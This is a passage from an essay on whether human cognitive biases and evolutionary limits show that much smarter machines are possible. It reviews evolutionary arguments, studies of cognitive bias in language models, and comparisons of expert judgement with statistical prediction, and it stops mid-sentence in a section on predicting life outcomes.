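In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths traced the character of human intelligence to three limits. People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples. They have limited computation, so they break large problems into smaller parts. They also have limited communication. Nobody can copy knowledge directly into another person's head, so it has to build up through teaching and culture. On this account, the limits that produce human biases also produce some of the most impressive features of human thought.

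None of these limits applies to machines in the same way. Machines still have limits, but engineers can change them. A machine can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, run on more chips, and pass on everything it has learned to an exact copy.

In 2012, Sotala cited Gigerenzer and Brighton for the idea that some biases are the best a brain can do. He replied that a digital mind could rewrite its procedures to suit its environment better or to take advantage of growing computing power.

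Sotala's response works better against resource rationality than against the paper he cited, by Gigerenzer and Brighton. Their main argument was about scarce data, and more computing power does not by itself help a mind that has only twenty examples to learn from. His other suggestion, fitting the procedures to the environment, is more useful when data is scarce, but it requires the machine to know something about that environment.

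Rewriting a mind may also be hard. Sotala noted that intelligence might be a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, in which case improvement could be slow. A machine could then have plenty of spare computing power and still use procedures designed for when it had less.

Even when a machine can make full use of extra computation, the benefit varies greatly. The person who earned 3.3 points a minute took one second per sample and five seconds per action, and was right 67% of the time. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster but acts no faster should take about twenty samples per decision. It would be right 74% of the time and earn 5.5 points a minute. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 6.

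Now suppose the machine does everything a hundred times faster, including acting. Acting still takes five times as long as sampling, so one sample per decision is still best. The machine would have the same bias as the person and be right just as often, but it would earn 333 points a minute. An experimenter who tested only for bias would conclude the two were equally intelligent.

On the resource-rational view, a bias is evidence of a limit, and the room for improvement depends on how much a mind gains when that limit is lifted. For the lever that pays out 70% of the time, unlimited thought adds at most 12 percentage points. In chess, extra computation can keep improving play long after a human player would have had to stop. Someone who stops thinking early takes the same kind of shortcut in both cases, so observing the shortcut doesn't show how much more thought would help.

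This view also takes the brain's computational limits as given. A brain could make excellent use of its resources and still be a poor brain, if evolution could have produced a better one. Lieder and Griffiths raise this possibility and leave it open.

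## What evolution's tuning says about better designs

Natural selection has been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years, which may suggest that little is left to improve. People reasoned in a similar way long before Darwin. In *The Deformed Transformed*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes how William Derham, an English clergyman, argued in lectures in 1711 that God had made every part of man in the best possible way. Since people were not as clever as they might be, Derham concluded that greater cleverness would harm them. He gave flying, squaring the circle and finding longitude at sea as examples of feats that God had wisely put out of reach. People with much the same brains as Derham's have since learned to fly and to find their longitude at sea, and have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible.

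Humphrey thinks that Darwin's followers hold a version of Derham's view. Derham believed that we live in the best of all possible worlds, and they believe that we live in the best, or nearly the best, of all *available* worlds. How far intelligence could exceed the human level depends on how much better the best possible world is than the best available one.

### Local and global optima

A design is at a local optimum when every small change would make it worse, and at the global optimum when no change of any size would make it better. Humphrey pictures a species as a hydrogen balloon floating under a ceiling full of hollows. The balloon rises into the nearest hollow and stays there, even if a much higher one is a few feet away, because it would have to sink a little to get out.

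Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that the human appendix is caught in this way. It gets infected easily, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection could kill people young, so our ancestors would probably have done better without one. But people whose genes give them a small appendix get appendicitis more often. Each step towards having no appendix therefore makes things worse until the last, but a surgeon can skip the intermediate steps and remove it.

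The same thing can happen with two changes that only work together. Suppose people with neither of two mutations leave 100 descendants on average, people with just one leave 98, and people with both would leave 105. Selection removes each mutation whenever it appears by itself. If each arises in one birth in a million, both arise together in one birth in a trillion, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. An engineer who understood the system could make both changes at once.

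Yudkowsky writes that evolution "never refactors its code". To refactor a program is to reorganise it without changing what it does, usually to make later improvements easier. Programmers do this all the time, but a mutation does not spread because of improvements it might allow a thousand generations later. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that evolution hardly ever reaches. Wheels are very efficient, and a tiny one turns inside the molecule that cells use to make their fuel. But wheels are almost unknown at the scale of organs, because half a wheel is no use to an animal.

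### Algernon's Law and the price of being cleverer

Yudkowsky (1996) had earlier supplied a slogan for the opposite side: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." It comes from *Algernon's Law*, a guide to raising human intelligence by brain surgery that he wrote as a teenager. Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

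The reasoning is that if a single mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, somebody would have been born with it by now, and it would have spread to everyone. Since nobody has noticed such a mutation spreading, either it does not exist or it has a drawback.

The law is narrower than it sounds, because "simple" has to mean simple for a mutation. A change that is easy for a surgeon or an engineer may be impossible for a mutation, in which case selection has never tested it. "Disadvantage" means fewer descendants, which many people would accept in exchange for a better mind. Yudkowsky wrote that the law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident", and from the start he listed ways to get round it, such as combining changes that are harmful one at a time.

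He later blamed the phrase on his wild and reckless youth and said he would rather call it a principle. He seems to have objected to the word "law" more than to the idea, because he kept warning that brains are hard to upgrade when each part has evolved to work with the others as they are.

Psychologists who study drugs for concentration and memory argue that many mental qualities have an optimal amount. Someone who concentrates too briefly finishes nothing, while someone who concentrates for too long misses better things to do. In line with this, the stimulant modafinil has improved test performance among people with lower IQs but not among those with higher ones. Mental abilities can also interfere with each other. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because every change of expression made a face look different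 to him. Bostrom and colleagues mention a strain of laboratory mice, engineered to have better memories, that were also more sensitive to pain. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?* (2025), a review of research on other animals, adds that brain tissue requires a lot of space and energy.

All this suggests that the brain is probably well balanced, but a well-balanced brain can still have almost any amount of room for improvement. For example, suppose a brain has 100 units of energy to divide between memory and abstract thought, and its score on each is the square root of the energy it gets. An even split gives 7.07 on each, or about 14.1 in total. A drug that moves 14 units from abstract thought to memory raises the memory score to 8 but lowers the other to 6, so the total drops to 14. Every other uneven split also lowers the total, so the even split is the best this brain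 can do with 100 units.

If the brain's energy budget rises a hundredfold, to 10,000 units, the even split is still best, and the total rises tenfold, to 141. If the scores rose with the logarithm of energy instead of its square root, the even split would again be best at both budgets, but the same increase in energy would only roughly double the total. Someone who knew only that the brain was perfectly balanced could not tell these two cases apart.

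### The first species over the threshold

Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the stupidest species able to start a civilisation rests on an argument about timing. Intelligence rose slowly among our ancestors until it was high enough for farming, writing and cities. Culture then changed far faster than genes could. The people who built civilisation would therefore have been only slightly cleverer than the minimum required.

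Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for how fast genes change. If a mutation gives its owners an advantage *s* in the number of descendants they leave, in a population of *N*, then roughly

$$\text{chance that it spreads to everyone} = 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} = \frac{2\ln N}{s}.$$

A 3% advantage is large by the standards of evolution. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with that advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, so selection has had little time to redesign the brain since, even if, as Yudkowsky notes, some geneticists think human genes have been changing much faster than before.

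Deliberate reasoning is also recent. Evolution has refined eyes and the brain areas that process vision for hundreds of millions of years, but arguing step by step in words is probably an ability of our own species and its close relatives. Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that such young mechanisms had not yet had time to become tangled up with one another, so little would have stopped selection from finding any simple improvement. This may be true of large improvements but is doubtful for small ones. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to go from one person in 10,000 to half the population. (The odds of carrying it have to rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1, and they grow by a factor of 1.001 per generation.) That is about 230,000 years, or most of the time that our species has existed, so many small improvements to human reasoning may not have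 had time to spread.

The claim that people *barely* cleared the threshold is less certain. Humans lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed. If they were clever enough from the beginning and lacked only a better climate or larger populations, their descendants had thousands of generations to get cleverer.

Even if people are just above the threshold, that doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go. Yudkowsky describes one way the upper limit could be low. Humans landed on the moon and chimpanzees did not, but much of the difference may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across many people and centuries. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once. If most of the gain came from that, a better brain would not bring another leap of the same size.

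His reply is that people may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, because they still cannot copy a complete skill into someone else's head. But he also points out that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. He considers it unlikely that all the big thresholds are behind us and admits that such claims are hard to confirm or refute from the historical record. That seems right, since the argument makes minds well above ours unsurprising but is equally consistent with minds only somewhat above ours.

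### What the growth of the brain shows

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues from this that extra thinking still brought substantial benefits throughout human evolution. Selection tends to spread energy around the body until a little more of it would do equal good anywhere, whether in the brain or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring hardly any benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When light becomes cheaper, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it than before.

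The inference is clever, but it covers only the range of intelligence that our ancestors have already passed through. Yudkowsky himself says that it gives almost no numbers. Human brain size also seems to have stopped increasing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and some people are born with unusually large heads without harm to their mothers, so the size of the birth canal cannot be the only reason the increase stopped.

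Brain size also explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, and Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation with mental ability at about 0.4. Brain size therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation, and some of that may be due to childhood nutrition or illness. Some people have brains a quarter larger than average, and they are not superintelligent. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, meaning the procedures the brain carries out.

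### Why people have not already evolved to be better

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg turned the old respect for nature's designs into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to improve a human trait must explain why we have "not already evolved to be that way." If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed since the trait evolved, people value something other than leaving descendants, or evolution could not produce the better version.

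They designed the test for drugs, surgery and genetic changes, and most of their examples are medical. The test is just as useful for asking what a designer of machines could improve on, and for comparing biases with limits of the brain's hardware.

Changed trade-offs are the obvious reason a larger brain could be better now even though evolution didn't produce one. Food was scarce for most of human history, and a newborn's brain uses about 60% of its body's energy. The head also had to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits. Machines never had them, because they run on electricity and can be as large as a building.

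Some biases may have the same explanation. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A cause of death that kills one person in a million each year would strike a band of 150 people about once in 6,700 years, so anyone in the band who could remember two cases would have good reason to worry. In a country of 330 million, it kills someone almost every day, and television can report every case. The same heuristic now misleads people because their examples come from a far larger population than the one it suited. In this case the error is easy to correct, since anyone can look up the death rate.

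A difference in values is the best answer for biases that help people get on with one another. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprinted, Hanson called many biases useful adaptations to social life. He gave no evidence for this there, but myside bias is a good candidate. Someone arguing over a share of the meat gains by persuading the others, whether or not the claim is fair, and people are probably more persuasive when they believe what they say. This would also explain why Stanovich and West found the abler students just as prone to myside bias as the rest. Greater ability should help people who are trying to be accurate and failing, but it need not help people who are arguing to win. (Other explanations would fit that result too.)

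If Hanson is right, such a bias does what it evolved to do, so it is not a sign of poor design. But it still leads to false beliefs, and a designer who wanted an accurate machine would have no reason to include it. Selection probably kept the damage small in matters of life and death, because people who deceived themselves about dangers such as lions left fewer descendants. It did not limit the damage in physics or medicine, where our ancestors had no stake.

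Brain size also depends on what is being optimized. Selection stops enlarging the brain when the same energy would produce more descendants if another organ used it, and that size may not be the best one for mathematics. Even great intelligence does not guarantee many descendants. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of the top of the human range, had one child. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) proposes that selection does not normally favour intelligence like ours, partly because the emotional and social complexity it requires does so much harm. If that is true, evolution stopped where it did because more intelligence no longer led to more descendants, and the human level is very little evidence of how intelligent a mind can be.

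The remaining answer, that evolution could not produce the better version, works best for the speed of nerves. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, so it can take part in at most about nine million sequential steps a day. By Yudkowsky's estimate, an ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion, more than ten million times as many. Bostrom and colleagues think evolution could probably never have produced fast silicon chips. They warn that this kind of answer fails if selection could have reached the same result by another route, but there seems to be none here, since no animal has nerves remotely as fast as a chip.

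It is much harder to show that evolution was unable to remove a bias. The conjunction fallacy might be an example. Judging things by resemblance is presumably much older than reasoning about probability. If the newer ability relies on the same mechanisms as the older one, separating them might take several changes that are useless or harmful on their own, and the fallacy would be like the appendix. But this is a guess. Doctors can compare people with large and small appendixes, whereas nobody has found people who are partway to better reasoning and worse off for it. People can also learn the conjunction rule in a few minutes, so whatever keeps the fallacy in place is not a hard limit on what the brain can do.

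### What the biases add

In 2013, Yudkowsky made the inference from biases more directly than he had in 2008, when he called them a hint. He wrote that some of his confidence that an AI could rapidly improve itself came from research on heuristics and biases, which suggested to him that humans are "very far short of optimal design". He conceded that no single study shows this and called it an impression that people get from long familiarity with the field.

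He had reason to care more about biases than about skulls and nerves. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, since humans came to dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. Biases are at least evidence about whether brains use good algorithms, while a narrow pelvis only explains why brains are not larger.

Cognitive biases are weak evidence that better designs are possible. A bias shows that the brain uses a bad algorithm only if a different one would have done better with the same tissue, information and goals. The availability heuristic fails this test if it worked well for people living in small bands, and myside bias fails it if the goal of reasoning was to win arguments. For most known biases, nobody has compared the brain's method with an alternative that meets all these conditions.

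Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on biases. Even "without the embarrassing news from experimental psychology", he writes, nobody knows of a reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. This shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter.

A machine designer would be free of the limits on nerve speed and head size even if every bias in the catalogue turned out to be an artefact of badly worded questions. Real biases would give the designer a list of mistakes to avoid, but the list would hardly change anyone's estimate of what a mind could do with ten million times as many steps in a day. That estimate depends on whether the task rewards extra steps, as with the square root and the logarithm in the invented brain, and experiments on human error do not measure this.

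## Whether machines escape human biases

Muehlhauser and Hanson disagreed about whether machines would share human biases. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser had in mind a design that approximates an optimal Bayesian decision network. In the passage Muehlhauser reprinted, Hanson expected even very smart AI to be biased but gave no reason.

A Bayesian decision network stores linked probabilities, an agent's options, and the value of each outcome. Because it calculates every answer from the same stored numbers, it cannot make some of the errors people make. Suppose it stores a 5% probability that Linda is a bank teller and a 40% probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller. It multiplies the two to get a 2% probability that she is both. A new description of Linda may change both stored numbers, but their product can never exceed the probability that she is a bank teller.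 Muehlhauser presumably wrote of approximations because exact calculation is far too slow in a large network. An approximation can reintroduce errors.

The most capable AI systems today are large language models, which were not built using the approach Muehlhauser called a leading one. They learn mostly from human text, and nobody writes down their probabilities or values. This doesn't refute Muehlhauser, who said only that engineers *could* build machines his way.

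### How a language model could pick up human biases

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, rewards the network for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If 85 of every 100 people who discuss the Linda problem online choose the feminist bank teller, a network that predicts them perfectly will assign that wrong answer a probability of 85%.

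Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of instructions and good responses. Many also ask people to rank the model's responses, train a second network to predict the rankings, and adjust the model until the second network rates its responses highly. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), attributes biases in the models both to the training text, which reflects people's errors, and to the biases of the people who rank the responses. Newer "reasoning models" write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them partly on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. This training should work against human biases, because the model earns no reward for copying a mistake.

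A model can make the same errors as humans for different reasons. *CogBias* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for such errors, attributes them to statistical patterns in the training text. The resource-rational defence of human shortcuts is that they save time and effort, but this does not apply to a model that has merely copied a mistake, because making the mistake saves it neither.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

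In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic problems from psychology. GPT-3 made the Linda error and several others that people make. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, it gave the same wrong answers as people.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, objected that three puzzles copied word for word were too few, and that GPT-3's training data probably included them along with their solutions. They prepared 150 new ones. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents. They gave the puzzles to a series of OpenAI's models and to about 450 people.

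| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003, a larger version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The weakest models showed hardly any bias, because they could not process the questions well enough to reach the tempting wrong answer. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". The bias grew as the models improved, until davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did, and then it disappeared within two generations. The pattern was similar for 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. Davinci-003 accepted the false assumption 72% of the time and people 64%, while ChatGPT-4 identified it 88% of the time.

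Size probably does not explain the improvement, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further. Writing out the steps helped somewhat. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer 29% of the time instead of 80%, but it made so many other mistakes that only 28% of its answers were correct. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when they told it not to explain its reasoning.

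It may also have seen many similar puzzles in training. Davinci-003 at first got every puzzle like the one about the camera wrong, but it got about 78% right after reading 30 solved examples. A model that learns to solve one kind of puzzle this way has not necessarily become more careful in general.

### Problems that models have seen before

Psychologists' famous problems appear all over the internet with their answers, so a model can get them right from memory. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a clear case of this in Jev. This model gives software quick choices and probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original conjunction problem. When the problem described a different person but kept the same logic, Jev chose wrongly in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%.

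Five hundred answers to one question show only that Jev is consistent about that question. But Imperatrice and colleagues then collected 15,000 answers to 30 conjunction problems, and Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of them. Other results did hold when the problems were rewritten. Jev solved three adapted puzzles from the reflection test every time. In both the original and the edited version of another problem, it never treated past spending as a reason to put more money into a bad project.

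Training text can also make a model look more biased than it is. The text describes classic experiments and their results, so a model may recognise an experiment and imitate its participants. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compared textbook experiments with versions that had the same structure but invented content. One effect never appeared in either version, and another grew stronger with the invented content. Testing only the textbook version can therefore overstate or understate a model's bias.

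It is also unclear how much a question must differ from familiar ones to count as new. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, notes that a slight variation on a known task may still count as one the model has seen. The potato and camera question is a slight variation on a famous puzzle about a bat and a ball. But people also do better on familiar kinds of problem, and we don't consider it cheating when a statistics student practises. The headroom argument depends on whether the skill carries over to new cases, and Jev's skill on conjunction problems often did not.

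### Where the biases come from

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's. They repeated this three times with different random settings because chance affects the results somewhat.

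They then measured 32 biases in each model. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether it should be more than 74%. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, which is evidence against fine-tuning data being the main cause. On a measure of how well each model fits its group, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The result held for two other pretrained models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. But 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a great deal, and all four models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

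A study of moral choices seems to conflict with this. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did.

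The difference was also large in everyday situations, such as deciding whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

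The models had another bias that people lacked, a tendency to answer "no". Asking whether to do something and asking whether not to do it should lead to the same decision, but the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people's answers and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models'. Some of this difference may come from a wider sensitivity to format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgements. This sensitivity makes it harder to tell which moral views a model has, and it is itself a flaw, since a label is no reason to change a moral decision.

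Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while neither appeared in the pretrained version or in Centaur, a version researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So in this case the biases did not come from imitating people's choices, but seem to have come from training the model to behave as its developers and users thought a good chatbot should.

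The two studies are compatible. Before fine-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues' models also scored close to zero on the three biases for which they reported scores both before and after. On one measure of how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, T5 went from -0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning, and OLMo from 0.04 to -0.32. Most of the models kept these opposite directions even after the swap. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring biases out, while pretraining strongly influences which ones appear and in which direction.

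### Whether longer reasoning removes biases

If biases come from thinking too little, reasoning models should have fewer of them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with either a similar model that did not reason at length or the same model with its reasoning switched off. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 answers.

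The score was the average shift between the two versions as a fraction of the answer scale, positive if the shift was in the usual human direction. Only anchoring was clearly human-like. Its average score of 0.163 means that an irrelevant number moved the answer by about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale.

Reasoning did not help. The reasoning models' shifts, ignoring direction, were larger by 0.031 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. No model's shifts became reliably smaller as it reasoned for longer. Reasoning for much longer might still help, since the longest reasoning in the test averaged only about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average.

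On most of the other biases, the models moved in the opposite direction from people. The framing effect was reliably reversed, with a score of -0.336, so the wording still affected the answers when it should not have. Loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, had an average score of -0.586, though the five items varied widely. Kraishan suggests that the models may have been choosing the option with the higher expected value. If so, they were following the norm of expected utility, at least for someone who values every dollar equally, and it would be odd to call this a bias.

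### Whether more capable models have fewer biases

On the classic tests, better models have fewer biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found. However, the classic tests are also the ones most likely to have been in the models' training data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews several other studies. In one, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its probability judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. In another, larger models gave probabilities that were more consistent with one another. A comparison of 11 models found less anchoring in the larger ones and in those trained to reason.

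Jhang also reviews a study in which stronger GPT models were still affected by anchors after being told to ignore them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports a test in which six models looked for errors in passages of text, after a prompt that sometimes stated how many there were. GPT-5.4 was the most affected by the stated number. When that number was too low, an index of the number's influence was 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the much older GPT-4o. It was 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.46 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.12 for the newer Gemini 3.1.

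The Gemini models were not better at the task, however. They stuck to their own counts, which were too low, even when the prompt gave the right number. The other models may also have had a sensible reason to trust the prompt, since a person who states how many errors there are often knows. Jhang designed a test to distinguish bias from reasonable trust. It gives a model the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, which is clearly irrelevant, or as a figure from a reliable source.

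The results also depend on the task. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models kept their first answer after new information had made a different one correct. GPT-5.1 did so 43% of the time on one kind of problem and 5% on another. The smaller GPT-5-mini did so 2% of the time on the first kind. In the largest comparison, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), 45 models answered in line with one of eight human biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

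Counting biases is therefore a poor way to measure intelligence, partly because a bias score compares two answers with each other and doesn't measure how close either is to the truth. Suppose the true value is 100, and an experimenter mentions either 50 or 150 before asking for an estimate. A program that answers 10 to every question has no anchoring bias but is wrong by 90. A program that answers 98 after the low number and 102 after the high one shows some anchoring but is wrong by only 2. GPT-1 had few human biases for much the same reason as the first program.

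Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, object to counting biases for a different reason. They accept Gigerenzer's point that a bias can be useful in the right environment, but they also argue that someone has to decide what the right answer is before a bias can be removed from a model. A self-driving car that stays on course and hits three people shows a bias towards inaction, but a car that turns and hits one is not neutral either. This argument is convincing for moral choices, where people disagree about the norm, but it doesn't justify the conjunction fallacy or being swayed by a random number.

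The evidence fits the idea that training removes biases most easily when the answer can be checked. Training can reward correct answers to the reflection puzzles and screening problems, but there is no answer key for how much of a budget to allocate. In Jhang's experiments, models came close to the lowest possible error on probability problems when they worked through the calculation in short steps. But asking a model to attach a weight to each of several estimates raised its average error by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone.

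A model that can write code could also use a short program to solve a screening problem by applying Bayes' rule exactly, which is close to what Muehlhauser had in mind. The program would be free of base-rate neglect, but the model would still have to turn the situation into numbers, and anchoring or framing could affect that step.

Hanson's forecast has been more accurate than Muehlhauser's so far, since capable models still have biases, including some that people lack. The third premise of the headroom argument is only that machines *could* be free of human errors, and ChatGPT-4's results on the reflection puzzles show that this is possible for at least one kind. The premise may matter less than it once seemed to, though, because machines can evidently outdo people at difficult intellectual work without losing every human bias. Language models proved long-open conjectures in mathematics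 while irrelevant numbers could still sway them in tests.

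## How much accuracy is left to gain

The fourth premise of the headroom argument is that avoiding human errors would bring large gains in many domains. Researchers have measured how well people and statistical methods predict real events. The room for improvement they found ranges from a quarter fewer missed court dates to almost nothing.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they left. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

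Researchers in Klein's tradition admire expert intuition, while those in Kahneman's mostly study experts' mistakes. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein wrote a joint paper on when to trust an expert and agreed on two conditions. The domain must be predictable enough, with stable relationships between observable cues and what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They rated medicine and firefighting as fairly predictable, and individual stock prices and long-term political events as practically unpredictable.

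Experts can therefore judge poorly either because their cues have little predictive value or because they use good cues badly. Stock pickers do badly because their cues are almost unrelated to future prices, so a flawless reasoner with the same cues would do badly too. A judge who decides which defendants can go home before trial may have useful cues and still not learn to use them, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A better reasoner could use those cues to make more accurate decisions than the judge.

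How much of the uncertainty a reasoner can remove depends on what it can observe. A player can't work out whether the next card from a shuffled pack is red, but can be certain after glimpsing it. In other cases, no practical observation would help. For example, Kahneman and Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can work out how.

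### Formulas against clinicians and judges

Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared predictions by clinicians or other experts with those of a formula or fixed rule, for outcomes such as a diagnosis or a student's grades. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people they were assessing, although an interview should give them extra information.

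The typical gain was real but modest. Most of the formulas were simple, though, and a method that made better use of the same records might have gained more.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), reports a larger gain. They used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City, where a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges were to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict this risk from facts the judge also had, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record.

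Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation where the model chose whom to release, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. For every 1,000 defendants, that is roughly 84 failures to appear instead of 112, or 153 people in jail instead of 264.

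Failures to appear fell by a quarter in relative terms, but the outcome changed for only about 28 defendants in 1,000. The gain comes from ranking defendants by risk more accurately. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which weakens a simulation like this. Kleinberg and colleagues got round the problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, since the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the model pick which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. The model chose better than the stricter judges had. However, no court had tried the policy, and judges may have had aims that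 the data did not record.

Some of the judges' error was inconsistency rather than cognitive bias. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. Such a model applies a judge's usual standards to every case and leaves out whatever varies from day to day, so some of the gain came from consistency. A judge with no systematic bias could still be inconsistent, and nobody could predict that from the catalogue of biases.

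### The Fragile Families Challenge

Some outcomes are hard to predict for everyone. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using data from a study that had followed 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. They used these to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced. The organisers withheld some of the answers and used them to score the predictions.

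They measured accuracy by

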